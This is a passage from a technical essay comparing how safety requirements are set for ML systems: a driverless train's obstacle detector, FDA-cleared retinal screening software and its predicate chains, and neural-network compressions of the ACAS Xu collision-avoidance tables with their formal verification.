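| Driver's errors per hour | 1 in 1,000 | A simplified assumption that Thomas and Conrad criticise |
| Collisions avoided in good visibility | 28% | Accident data, in Tagiew and Balaji |
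| Collisions avoided in all conditions | 12% | The same accident data |

These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict one another. A driver who sees a person at 240 m and brakes immediately from 120 km/h has made no error but still hits the person. This case counts as a success in the first row and a failure in the third. "As good as a driver" can therefore mean a detector that overlooks one obstacle in a hundred, or a train that avoids about a quarter of its collisions in daylight. Thomas and Conrad take the accident figures as a strong reason to reconsider the driver as a benchmark. It is also hard to say what a company would be carrying over, because the reference system has no written specification and its measured performance depends on which part of the outcome the analyst attributes to the driver. A German working group has been drafting DIN SPEC 91516, a specification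 on human performance in the driving task, partly to settle this.

### Where safe.trAIn got its 1%

The project aimed to show how to make a safety case for the perception system of a driverless regional train. It planned to produce a prototype and an outline of the safety case, not a product ready for approval. Its safety target was a 1% probability of failure on demand, meaning that the system may miss at most one in a hundred dangerous obstacles that it should detect. The project chose this measure rather than an hourly failure rate because a regional train meets such an obstacle less than once a year.

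Meller and colleagues give two origins for the 1% target. In one part of their report, safety experts derive it from a risk analysis with event trees, which follow an initial event through its possible consequences. The result agrees with ATO-Risk. In another part, the 1% is Hinzen's error rate for drivers. The project had planned an explicit risk analysis, then decided to compare with the driver instead. Zeller's (2025) keynote on the results, *safe.trAIn*, accordingly presents the target as "overall as good as driver", while Thomas and Conrad list the same 1% under explicit estimation.

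Agreement between the two methods could be good evidence for the number, provided that the event trees did not use the driver's error rate as an input. The choice of legal route still matters because it determines which requirement the 1% has to meet. If a train runs 5,000 hours a year, meets one dangerous obstacle in that time and has a 1% chance of missing it, it will miss one obstacle every 500,000 hours on average. If an assessor treated each miss as a failure leading directly to a fatal accident, the design target would be 20 times stricter than that rate for accidents with few victims and 2,000 times stricter for catastrophic accidents. A company that has established the driver as a reference system does not have to make that risk estimate.

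A 1% target is also far easier to test. Under the bound for failure-free records, about 300 scenarios without a miss support it at 95% confidence, while the strictest design target requires 3 billion hours without a failure. But the scenarios must resemble what trains will encounter, and the project could make only limited test runs on working railways, so it planned to do much of the testing in a virtual test field.

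Meller and colleagues equate the target with SIL 2. In IEC 61508, the SIL 2 band for functions that act rarely starts just below 1%, so the target is at the edge of that band. According to Thomas and Conrad, ATO-Risk had assigned different driving functions levels from SIL 1 to SIL 3.

To turn the target into something a machine-learning team can measure, safe.trAIn equated it with recall, the share of real obstacles that the detector finds:

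$$\text{probability of failure on demand} = 1 - \text{recall}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Here *TP* is the number of obstacles detected and *FN* the number missed. This translation is useful because *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) had reported that no widely accepted metric connected railway safety requirements with AI developers. But recall has to refer to a whole encounter with an obstacle, since a train can brake in time even if the detector misses a person in several frames, or too late even if it finds the person in most frames. Zeller specifies that the project would evaluate recall over scenarios and against the definitions of the safety functions. Recall also ignores false alarms, so a detector that reported an obstacle everywhere would score 100%. The system therefore needs a separate limit on unjustified emergency braking, which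 Thomas and Conrad include among the typical safety goals.

### From the driver's rule book to the detector

The driver's instructions didn't provide the remaining numbers. Deutsche Bahn's rule book requires the driver to watch the line, the signals, the level crossings and the overhead wires, and to look out for irregularities that could endanger the train. An experienced person can work with the word "irregularities", but for the detector, the Siemens Mobility team had to specify how far away it must find an object of a given size, brightness and reflectivity, and which classes of object require a reaction. The team left it to the railway operator to list the objects that should or should not trigger a reaction.

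They also divided the space ahead into three zones. In the widest, the system only observes. It prepares to respond when an object enters the warning zone, which is closer to the train's path, and starts an immediate safety reaction when anything enters the danger zone. None of these boundaries existed in the driver's rules, so the team still had to derive a great deal after choosing the driver as the reference.

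The choice of what to detect also went beyond copying existing requirements. The project set two objectives, to find heavy obstacles that could injure passengers and to find people on the track. Meller and colleagues describe both as matching the driver's current duties. Zeller's slides instead tie the protection of passengers to the existing rules, and describe the protection of people on the track as probably necessary for public acceptance. This distinction fits a rule about dangers to the train, which covers heavy obstacles more clearly than people on the track.

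To reach a low miss rate, the design combines cameras with laser scanners, and learned detectors with conventional ones. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (2023) shows why redundancy is attractive when risk is estimated explicitly. If the channels fail independently, their miss rates multiply, so two detectors that each miss 10% of obstacles together miss 1%. But if 5% of obstacles appear in fog that blinds both, the combined rate can't fall below 5%. Ariane 5's two identical units were an extreme case of shared failure. Different sensors and algorithms make shared failures less likely, but engineers still have to test for them.

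The second source of requirements was the known weaknesses of AI systems, such as lack of robustness or inaccurate labels. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers work out what each weakness means for this train, write verifiable requirements, and then choose measurements and countermeasures. For inaccurate labels, the project developed a process that combines manual inspection with automated checks, and studied how labelling accuracy affects the model's performance.

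*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) lists 22 such concerns and reports that the project found suitable methods for most of them. But the thresholds often depend on expert judgement, because nobody can determine exactly how much a given amount of label error or lack of robustness changes the risk of a collision. A detector could meet all these requirements and still miss more than 1% of obstacles.

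Four of the relevant concerns remained open. The project could not show that results from synthetic images hold for real ones. It had no sufficient method for unusual cases, did not address the model's uncertainty, and had not applied the available methods for detecting changes in the data during operation. The gap between synthetic and real images is the most awkward, because dangerous obstacles are rare and a virtual test field has to supply many of them. Until somebody closes that gap, a recall of 99% in simulation is weak evidence that the train meets the target on a real line. Zeller and Schnitzer dismiss a further concern, that the meaning of the categories might change over time, arguing that humans will not evolve during the life of a train.

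The project's classification of operating conditions became DIN DKE SPEC 99004, which describes how to specify the ODD of an automated train. Limiting the ODD can make the detection requirements much easier to meet. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, a German programme for digital railways, describes the AutomatedTrain project as covering driverless shunting and stabling without passengers at up to 40 km/h. At that speed, a train braking at 1 m/s² stops in about 62 m. Railway International's *Siemens Mobility Achieves Milestone in AutomatedTrain Rail Project* reports tests of such runs with a Mireo regional train.

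European work on main-line operation has continued to derive new requirements. R2DATO's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026), from the EU's rail research partnership, derives them from the ways three main modules of an automated train could fail, including the module that drives it. The safety team lists open points that affect safety and says its requirements still have to be added to the system specification, which will take long discussions with the designers. The team did not know whether anyone had planned time or staff for this.

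## Retinal screening software: the first device sets requirements that later devices inherit

A European railway company can choose between comparing its system with an earlier one and estimating the risk afresh, but for a US medical device maker the choice mostly depends on whether a similar device is already on the market. If there isn't one, and the risk is low to moderate, the maker can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a De Novo classification. The FDA then defines a new type of device and writes "special controls", requirements that every device of that type must meet. Later makers can use the 510(k) route by showing that their device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, called the predicate. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, the predicate establishes the new device's classification and special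 controls, and the safety and effectiveness information needed for the comparison.

IDx-DR was the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. The agency granted the device's De Novo request on 11 April 2018, and BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* noted at the time that later devices could use IDx-DR as a predicate. Innolitics' *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists seven later clearances of the same type, the latest on 2 July 2026.

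### The trial behind IDx-DR

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get eye exams as often as recommended. IDx-DR allows primary care offices to test for the disease. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye with one camera model, the Topcon NW400. Software on a remote server then reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy, or that the images are too poor to tell.

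*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the software on 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor held the locked software so that the company could not access it. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic images of the same patients, and three expert readers graded them by majority vote.

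The trial produced usable results for 819 people. The experts found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of them, and IDx-DR flagged 173, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It cleared 556 of the 621 others, a specificity of 89.5%. It flagged every patient with the more advanced grades of retinopathy. In an earlier laboratory test, an almost identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97%. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to novice photographers, a less selected group of patients and a reference standard that used more of the retina than the software analyzes.

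The trial report states that IDx-DR exceeded goals of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Those figures were the performance the trial was designed to detect, but success required only ruling out a true sensitivity below 75% and a true specificity below 77.5%. With 198 diseased patients, an observed sensitivity of about 81% would have met the sensitivity requirement. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, which rules out 75% but does not rule out a true value below 85%.

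The goals reflected expected enrolment and "pre-specified regulatory requirements", so neither number is visibly derived from harm to patients. For comparison, Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading standard. This suggests that the software is at least as good as the usual examination, but ophthalmologists did not examine the same patients this way in the trial.

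### Special controls with no pass mark

Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's decision summary. The agency identified three risks: unnecessary procedures after a false alarm, delayed treatment after a missed case, and poor images submitted by an operator. It considered a missed case tolerable because retinopathy progresses slowly and later screenings offer more chances to find it. A false alarm leads to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway. The FDA weighed these risks against the benefit of earlier detection in people who might otherwise go unscreened, and it concluded that special controls could manage the remaining risks.

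The controls require a maker to:

- analyse the software's hazards and describe its algorithms, image requirements and cybersecurity;
- measure sensitivity, specificity and predictive values in clinical testing under the expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals;
- measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera;
- provide operator training and test whether it works;
- write a protocol stating how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness;
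- label the device with its measured performance and with warnings, including one against using it to screen for other diseases.

The last warning is about a hazard of screening without a specialist. Six of the 11 trial participants with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, received a negative result for retinopathy. An ophthalmologist might have noticed the enlarged cup. Clinics can learn of this hazard from the label, but the warning does not remove it.

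These controls are derived requirements, since each addresses a risk that the FDA had identified. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022) put them into the federal regulations, and they still apply in the same form. None of them contains an accuracy figure, so a later company inherits a list of things to measure but has to agree with the FDA on how good the results must be. This is safer than what Ariane 5 inherited, because the company must test again instead of trusting an old conclusion.

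### Two devices cleared against it

Eyenuk's EyeArt and AEYE Health's AEYE-DS both used IDx-DR as their predicate. The details come from the companies' 510(k) summaries, which Innolitics reproduces in *EyeArt* and *AEYE-DS*.

| | IDx-DR (2018) | EyeArt (2020) | AEYE-DS (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Topcon NW400 | Two Canon models | Topcon NW400 |
| Photographs per eye | 2 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Result | One per patient | One per eye, plus a second for sight-threatening disease | One per patient |
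| People analysed in the trial | 819 | 655 | 462 |
| Sensitivity | 87.4% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| Specificity | 89.5% | 85.6% | 91.4% |

The accuracy figures for EyeArt are per eye, not per patient, and come from its largest primary care group. The AEYE-DS figures are based on one photograph per eye.

Both companies inherited the intended use, nearly the same patient population and the special controls, but they ran their own trials for everything that depended on the trained model. Eyenuk had planned its trial before a predicate existed, to support its own De Novo request. To match the intended use more closely, it later limited the analysis to 655 of 915 eligible participants, leaving out groups such as people under 22 and people from specialist retina clinics.

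AEYE Health's trial required the lower confidence bounds to exceed 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. This was a stricter test than IDx-DR's, and IDx-DR would have narrowly missed the sensitivity goal with its lower bound of 81.8%. AEYE-DS passed using one photograph per eye, with lower bounds of 83.3% for sensitivity and 88.2% for specificity. When AEYE-DS used two photographs per eye, as IDx-DR does, its lower bound for specificity was 85.2%, below the goal.

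The FDA cleared both modes. AEYE Health argued that lower specificity would only send more people for an eye examination, that sensitivity was slightly higher with two photographs, and that most users would choose the simpler mode. The argument makes clinical sense, and the one-photograph mode was the trial's primary test. But if 85% specificity is safe enough, the original 87% limit needed a better justification. The company also made its argument after seeing the result, and a limit does little to control risk if the manufacturer can explain away missing it.

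### What equivalence shows when the models differ

IDx-DR has separate detectors for the lesions that doctors look for, such as small haemorrhages, and another model combines their outputs. Its developer trained the neural-network detectors on over a million image patches. EyeArt uses an ensemble of deep-learning models that Eyenuk developed independently. In its submission, Eyenuk acknowledges that the algorithms differ but says this raises no new questions of safety or effectiveness, and cites its clinical data in support.

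That argument depends mostly on the clinical data. Eyenuk can use the shared intended use to decide which disease to test for and in which patients, but not to predict how often a network trained on different images will be wrong. Without the new trial, the similarity argument would cover the task but not the network that performs it.

Even if trials show that two devices each miss 13% of cases, they could miss entirely different patients. AEYE Health compared its results with those from IDx-DR's trial, but the comparison can't establish which device is better because the trials had different patients. About 12% of AEYE Health's participants had the disease, compared with about 24% in the IDx-DR trial, which had deliberately recruited people with poorly controlled blood sugar. The sensitivity estimate for AEYE-DS also comes from only 57 patients with the disease, and its interval of 83.3%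 to 97.2% overlaps IDx-DR's.

Equivalent devices can also differ in repeatability. IDx gave 24 people repeated tests with different operators and cameras, and 23 received the same result on every usable test. In Eyenuk's study of three operators, the results for a given eye agreed 90.3% of the time. The studies were designed differently, which may explain part of the gap. The special controls require each company to measure the variation in its device's results but set no limit on it.

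*Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI software for coronary arteries, draws the same distinction. Clearance establishes that a device is equivalent to a predicate, but not that current devices give comparable results or that patients benefit. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports an August 2026 study that found only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices had been tested for whether they improve patients' health.

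A new camera can require a new trial even when the software comes from the same company. IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, later paired its software with a handheld camera that takes one image per eye, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the trial the company ran at eight primary care sites in 2023. The camera is part of the model's operating conditions, as the trajectory was for Ariane 5's reference units, but here the company tested the change.

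### Longer chains of predicates

All the retinal devices do roughly the same job. Radiology has many more devices, and the last device in a chain of comparisons there can do a very different job from the first. Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, traced the predicates of 98 AI programs that help radiologists detect, diagnose or prioritise disease. For 73 of them, the chain led back to an original device with the same kind of function. The other 25 descended from two programs, QuantX for breast lesions and OsteoDetect for bone fractures, and several had changed function along the chain.

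Transpara, which looks for breast cancer on mammograms, used the fracture detector OsteoDetect as its predicate. Transpara then became the most commonly cited predicate for later breast software of its class. EchoGo Pro, which looks for coronary artery disease on ultrasound, claimed equivalence to a program for breast lesions on ultrasound. Youssef and colleagues accept that such claims may satisfy the FDA's definition of substantial equivalence, but consider the devices far from equivalent in diagnostic function.

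A fracture detector's performance doesn't show how well a different network finds tumours. The chain is less alarming if the maker of the breast software tested it thoroughly on breast images, as the retinal companies did with their own patients, but outsiders often can't tell whether it did. Of the 98 public summaries, 56 did not explain how the company had established the correct answers for its images, and none included the instructions given to the people who labelled them. Youssef and colleagues worked from public documents, and the FDA may have seen more.

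Other studies find that many chains begin with a device that does not use AI. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, examined devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 and found that more than a third originated from a device without AI. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, counted 155 AI devices with 510(k) clearance in 2024, which relied on 141 different primary predicates. Fifty of those predicates did not use AI. Only four of the 141 had entered the market through De Novo, and the other 137 through a 510(k) comparison.

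A predicate device without AI can still supply an intended use and a list of clinical hazards. But its makers had no reason to ask what happens when the training images come from only one hospital or the labels are inconsistent, so requirements that address these problems have to come from the FDA or the new device's maker.

### Do weak predicates lead to recalls?

The best evidence on this covers medical devices in general. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) started with 156 devices that had a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. The researchers identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those had a predicate with its own Class I recall. Devices descended from recalled predicates had 6.4 times the matched controls' risk of a later Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

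*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) used a larger sample of 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018, of which 11.4% were later recalled. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled (2.8 to 15.8), though fewer than 1% of devices cited such predicates. Both results are associations. A predicate and its descendants often share a hazardous use, so both could be recalled even if every inherited requirement were sound.

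Recall studies of AI devices have looked at clinical evidence instead of predicates:

| | Ren and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices studied | 903 | 950 |
| Devices recalled | 43 | 60 |
| Finding on clinical evidence | 7.8% recalled without a clinical study, 2.6% with one | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without clinical validation |

The first column comes from Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, and the second from Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Ren and colleagues found a much larger gap between types of product. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone software, which includes retinal screening programs. Lee and colleagues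 found that 43% of the 182 recall events in their sample came within a year of clearance.

Neither study included predicates among its factors, so whether predicates are linked to recalls remains untested for AI devices as a group. Recalls are also a poor measure of a screening program's mistakes, because a patient who gets a false negative result may later lose their sight without anyone connecting it to the software. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that companies did not label as recalls.

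### Approving changes in advance

A trained model can change after clearance, and the 2018 special controls accounted for this. IDx's protocol set how far the device's specifications could change before the company had to file a new 510(k). Makers often file again. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) identifies updates as clearances in which a company cites its own earlier AI device of the same type. Of the seven retinal clearances since IDx-DR, four went to companies that already had a device in the class.

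A predetermined change control plan lets a company avoid some of these submissions. The company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will carry out and test each one, what results it will accept, and what risks the changes bring. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it agrees, the company can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Congress gave the plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI software in December 2024.

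For a retinal detector, a plan might allow retraining on new images from the same camera if the lower confidence bound for sensitivity stays above 82%. Setting this limit in advance is better than choosing it after seeing the results, but a weak model could still pass by luck if the company makes enough attempts. Suppose it tests 20 retrained versions, each slightly too weak and each with a 2.5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.975^{20}$, or about 40%. A good plan would limit the number of attempts or require fresh test images. It would also include a way to detect when the patients in the test set no longer resemble those in the clinic.

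The plans also affect what later companies inherit, because the 2022 law requires a competitor to compare its device with the version that the FDA originally cleared, before any changes under the plan. This prevents companies from basing equivalence claims on versions that the agency never reviewed individually. It also means that, after several updates, the predicate may be a model that no clinic still uses.

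## Aircraft collision avoidance: using an existing table as the specification for a neural network

The existing design of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, looks up its advice in tables that cover about 450 million situations. These tables need more memory than many aircraft computers have, so researchers tried to train neural networks that give the same advice using far less. They already had the right answers in the tables, whereas makers of retinal screening software have to establish the right answer for every test image.

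### What the tables contain

Once a second, ACAS Xu issues the aircraft that carries it (the ownship) one of five advisories about a nearby aircraft (the intruder): clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The advisory depends on seven inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

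The designers calculated the tables in advance. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action changes the probabilities of what happens next, and calculated the expected cost of every advisory in every state on a grid. The tables store these costs as scores, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, worked with five tables, one for each previous advisory, each with nearly 90 million entries and taking up 944 MB. Earlier publications put the total at just over 2 GB. For comparison, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, cite a current flight management computer with 512 MB of working memory.

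The networks are much smaller than the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of 45 that together need less than 3 MB. Each network handles one previous advisory and one of nine values for the time until loss of vertical separation. It takes the other five inputs and has six hidden layers with 300 units in total.

RTCA and EUROCAE, which write American and European aviation standards, published minimum performance standards for ACAS Xu in December 2020 (DO-386 and ED-275), and Boniol and colleagues describe its tables as certified. The 45 networks, by contrast, are research prototypes that reproduce an early version of the tables.

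### Matching the table

Christensen and colleagues' main functional requirement for their own networks is that they give the same advisory as the table at every grid point. This provides a complete specification, which a pedestrian detector lacks. Engineers normally keep some data back to see how a model copes with new cases. Here the training data already contain every case on the grid, so Christensen and colleagues train and test on the same data, and a network that memorises them meets the requirement.

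A network can reproduce the scores closely and still give the wrong advice. Suppose the table scores a weak left turn at 10.0 and a strong left turn at 10.2. If the network gives them 10.15 and 10.05, each score is within 1.5% of the table's, but their order is reversed and the aircraft gets a different instruction.

Boniol and colleagues measured how often this happens in five of the 45 networks. The networks matched the table at 92% to 99% of grid points where its advisory is clear of conflict, but at only 57% to 70% of those where it calls for a turn. States that need no turn fill a large and fairly uniform part of the grid, so an average over all states would hide most of the problem. Some of the gap may come from a version difference, since these tables have ten values for the time until loss of vertical separation and the networks have nine. The measure also counts a weak left turn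 in place of a strong one as the same error as a turn in the wrong direction. Even so, a network that departs from the table in a third of the states that need a turn does not meet a requirement to match it.

In Christensen and colleagues' experiments, training smaller networks on the advisory alone, without the scores, cut the share of grid points they got wrong by at least a factor of ten. But a network trained this way doesn't output the scores, and according to Boniol and colleagues, ACAS Xu needs them when there are several intruders because it combines the scores for each one. Engineers who reuse the table as a specification therefore have to decide whether the network must reproduce the scores or only the advisories.

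They also have to decide what should happen between the table's grid points, where real aircraft will often be. Boniol and colleagues describe a system that uses the nearest point, while Christensen and colleagues write that the original implementations interpolate between neighbouring scores. A network computes its own scores there. Katz and colleagues think this may be an advantage, because a smooth network can sometimes outperform the table. If so, strictly requiring the network to match the table would count some improvements as errors.

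### Proving properties instead

The other approach is to write down properties that good advice should have and prove that the network has them. This is a partial specification, and it does not depend on the table being right. Katz and colleagues wrote ten such properties. One of them states that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, the network will not advise clear of conflict. As an input condition, it reads

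$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad |\theta| \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960,$$

where ρ is the distance in feet, θ the direction of the intruder and ψ its heading, both in radians relative to the ownship's heading, and the speeds are in feet per second. A ψ of π means that the aircraft are flying in opposite directions. The output condition is that clear of conflict must not have the lowest of the five scores.

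Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, searches for an input that meets the first condition and breaks the second. Each hidden unit passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so 300 units could in principle produce 2³⁰⁰ combinations to check. Reluplex avoids most of them by treating a unit's two states as separate cases only when it has to. If it finds no violation, the property holds throughout the region, including between grid points, which testing cannot show. However, the program uses rounded arithmetic, and although Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error, they do not claim that this guarantees the proofs are correct.

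Nine years later, Boniol and colleagues checked the same properties on the tables themselves:

| Property | Networks, Katz and colleagues | Tables, Boniol and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching: not clear of conflict | Proved on all 42 tested | Holds on all five |
| Intruder directly ahead, flying away more slowly: not clear of conflict | Proved on all 42 tested | Holds on all five |
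| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | Proved on the one tested | Broken on two |
| Intruder far away (two versions): clear of conflict | Each proved on one network | Both hold on all five |
| Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | Proved on the one tested | Holds on all five |
| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | No answer within the time limit | Broken on two |
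| Large vertical separation after a weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | Refuted on the one tested | Holds on the one table it applies to |
| Intruder distant and much slower: clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 | Proved on 41, no answer on 4 | Not comparable |
| Intruder distant and much slower: clear of conflict never scores worst | Refuted on 35, proved on 1 | Not comparable |

The last two properties concern scores. Boniol and colleagues report violations of them on three tables, but the compressed form they checked stores only the winning advisory, so those violations are hard to interpret.

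Katz and colleagues dealt with their two refuted properties in opposite ways. In one case, the network's advice after a "weak left" advisory violated the property and also disagreed with the table, and they planned to retrain the network. In the other, 35 networks gave "clear of conflict" the worst score for a distant, slow intruder. They kept these networks and decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. Both decisions may be right. But a property that can be set aside when a network violates it is still a first guess at good behaviour rather than a safety requirement, and the proof attempt tests that guess as well as the network.

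Boniol and colleagues' results don't quite support their claim that several properties proved on networks fail on the tables. The tables break the rule about an intruder from the left only when the previous advisory was a weak or strong right. Katz and colleagues tested that rule only when the previous advisory was clear of conflict, and the table obeys it there too. The rule against strong turns also fails only in cases that Reluplex did not cover, and Reluplex had not proved it anyway. The tables and the properties as written still disagree. The first rule may be too strict, since an aircraft already turning right may need only a weak turn, or the table may be wrong. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the table or the property should be treated as correct.

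### From one answer to a whole encounter

Even a property that everyone accepts may be a poor measure of whether a network prevents collisions. In the head-on example, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in under a second. A strong turn moves the ownship about 22 feet sideways in that time. Researchers define a near mid-air collision for this system as passing within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. If the two aircraft are at the same height, all 42 networks can satisfy the property and the encounter still ends in a near mid-air collision, because the outcome depends on the advice given during the previous minute.

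Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, argue that a safety guarantee must account for how the aircraft move. This is called closed-loop analysis because each advisory changes the aircraft's position, which then changes the next advisory.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove closed-loop safety for the 45 networks under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an ownship that obeyed every advisory at once, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. They divided all possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards one second at a time, looking for a path that began with the aircraft out of range of each other. To keep the search finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks.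 The search usually found such a path in under a minute. They then replayed the encounters with the original networks and no rounding, and the near-collisions still occurred.

In one case, a fast intruder comes into range and the networks command a turn immediately, but the ownship is too slow to get clear. A longer detection range might fix that. In a more worrying case, the intruder is catching up from behind, and the networks turn the ownship back into its path when the ownship was already moving away from it. In a third, which lasts 159 seconds, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, as the direction to the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. The input then jumps from −π to π although the aircraft have barely moved. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same jump causes errors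 in their own horizontal networks, and suggest using the sine and cosine of the angle as inputs instead.

Random simulation would have been a poor way to find these cases. Developers had assessed the original system with 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran batches of the same size, with starting conditions spread evenly over the operating range. They found about 17 near-collisions per batch when the aircraft were at the same height, but only about one near-collision per 14 batches when the aircraft were approaching each other's height. Across 150 million same-height simulations, no near-collision involved an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

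These results don't show that ACAS Xu makes flying more dangerous. No system can save a slow aircraft from every fast one. Developers usually judge collision avoidance by how much it reduces the total number of near-collisions, so a system can be worth having even if it occasionally causes one. Bak and Tran also tested only the networks, so their results don't show which errors came from compression and which the table would have made too. Requiring the networks to match the table would remove only the errors that came from compression.

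They did prove one version safe, with rounded inputs and an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots). The standards cover speeds only up to 600 knots, so the proof applies to about ten knots of the system's intended speed range.

Properties of single outputs can show that a whole encounter is safe if they come from an analysis of how the aircraft move. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses such a property for networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. It builds on an earlier proof that an aircraft stays safe, for an unlimited time, as long as every advisory lies within a certain envelope. It then checks whether the network stays inside the envelope, and the evaluation found regions where it does not. This property is fully derived because it follows from the hazard, whereas Katz and colleagues based theirs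 on expectations about sensible advice.

### Falling back on the table

A hybrid design uses the network only where its advisories have been verified as consistent with the table. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, explored how to compress the tables while keeping the system safe and certifiable. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the design divides the input space into boxes whose edges are the table's grid values. A verification program then checks whether every advisory the network could give in each box is consistent with the table. If the program can't confirm this for a box, the table's entries for that box go into a store called the safety net. In flight, the system checks the safety net first and runs the network only if it finds no entry there.

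Damour and colleagues tried this on part of the problem, with both speeds fixed and the aircraft already at the same height, which left 304,000 boxes. Their two best networks matched the table about 95% of the time. The safety nets needed only 162 and 39 kB, but the networks took up 122 and 218 MB, far more than the 45 small networks.

Christensen and colleagues have since built a version that others can reproduce, using simplified public tables. They ran each network on every grid point and stored every mistake:

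| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The networks get 2.23% of vertical points wrong, which requires about 800,000 corrections, and these account for nearly all of that system's size. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB.

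With this design, the system matches the table however well the network was trained, because a worse network only needs a longer list of corrections. Christensen and colleagues use this to answer guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA, which asks developers to bound how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on its training data. Statistical bounds of this kind are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. Here the developers can check every permitted input, so the system will receive no new ones in use.

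That holds only because the system rounds each real situation to the nearest grid point before looking up an answer. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization (2021)* had proposed the same step so that a network could be verified by running it on a finite list of inputs. This gives certainty at the grid points but assumes, without testing, that the nearest one is close enough. Damour and colleagues' boxes also cover the space between the points, which is a stronger guarantee, though over a much smaller slice. The approach is also hard to scale. The public horizontal tables fix both speeds at 200 feet per second, and covering the full range in the standard would take about 1.2 billion points for each part of the system, more than 20,000 times as many.

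The hybrid also reproduces any mistake in the table. Christensen and colleagues have shown only that its output agrees with the table at every grid point, although they call the output "100% correct". Like Ariane 5's reference units, the hybrid could meet an inherited specification that does not suit the new aircraft.

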